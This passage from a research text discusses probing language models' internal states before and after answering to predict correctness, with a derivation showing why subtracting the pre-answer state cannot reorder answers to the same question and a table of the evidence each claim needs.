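*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own state before it answers predicts its success better than another model's state does. Over full test sets, it generally didn't. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. On questions where only one of the two was right, a model's own state had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. That fits the small difference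 Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models.

The strictest control is to sample several answers to one question and compare a correct one with an incorrect one. They share a pre-answer state, so if a pre-answer probe doesn't give a tie, information about the answer has leaked into the supposedly earlier reading. This test also shows something about subtraction. For answers $A$ and $B$ to the same question,

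$$w^\top(h_{\text{post}}^A - h_{\text{pre}}) - w^\top(h_{\text{post}}^B - h_{\text{pre}}) = w^\top(h_{\text{post}}^A - h_{\text{post}}^B).$$

Two answers to the same question share the same pre-answer state, so subtracting that state changes both of a linear probe's scores by the same amount. For a fixed probe direction $w$, the subtraction therefore can't change which answer scores higher. It can help only in comparisons across questions, where question difficulty could also explain a difference in scores, or by leading training to a better $w$.

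### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The pre-answer state predicts correctness beyond the question's difficulty | On new kinds of question, the probe beats classifiers that use the question's words, length and difficulty |
| The post-answer state reveals errors that the text doesn't | With independently judged labels, the probe beats a trained reader of the question and answer |
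| The model knows more than it says | The probe beats the model's own output scores, not just its written answers |
| The model's state contains information about its own abilities | On questions where two models differ, its own state predicts its success better than the other model's state does |
| Writing the answer improves the estimate | The post-answer probe wins with matched prompts, layers and labels, and a neutral text of equal length doesn't give the same gain |
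| The change between the two states is informative | A detector with both states beats one with only the post-answer state, on the same data |
| The model uses the information | Changing it alters behaviour more than an equally large control change, and forcing the first words doesn't have the same effect |
| The comparison exposes confabulation | It separates the model's own invented answers from correct ones better than the post-answer state alone does |
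| The comparison exposes post-hoc rationalization | It picks out runs in which changing the early or suggested answer changes the steps of the argument to fit |
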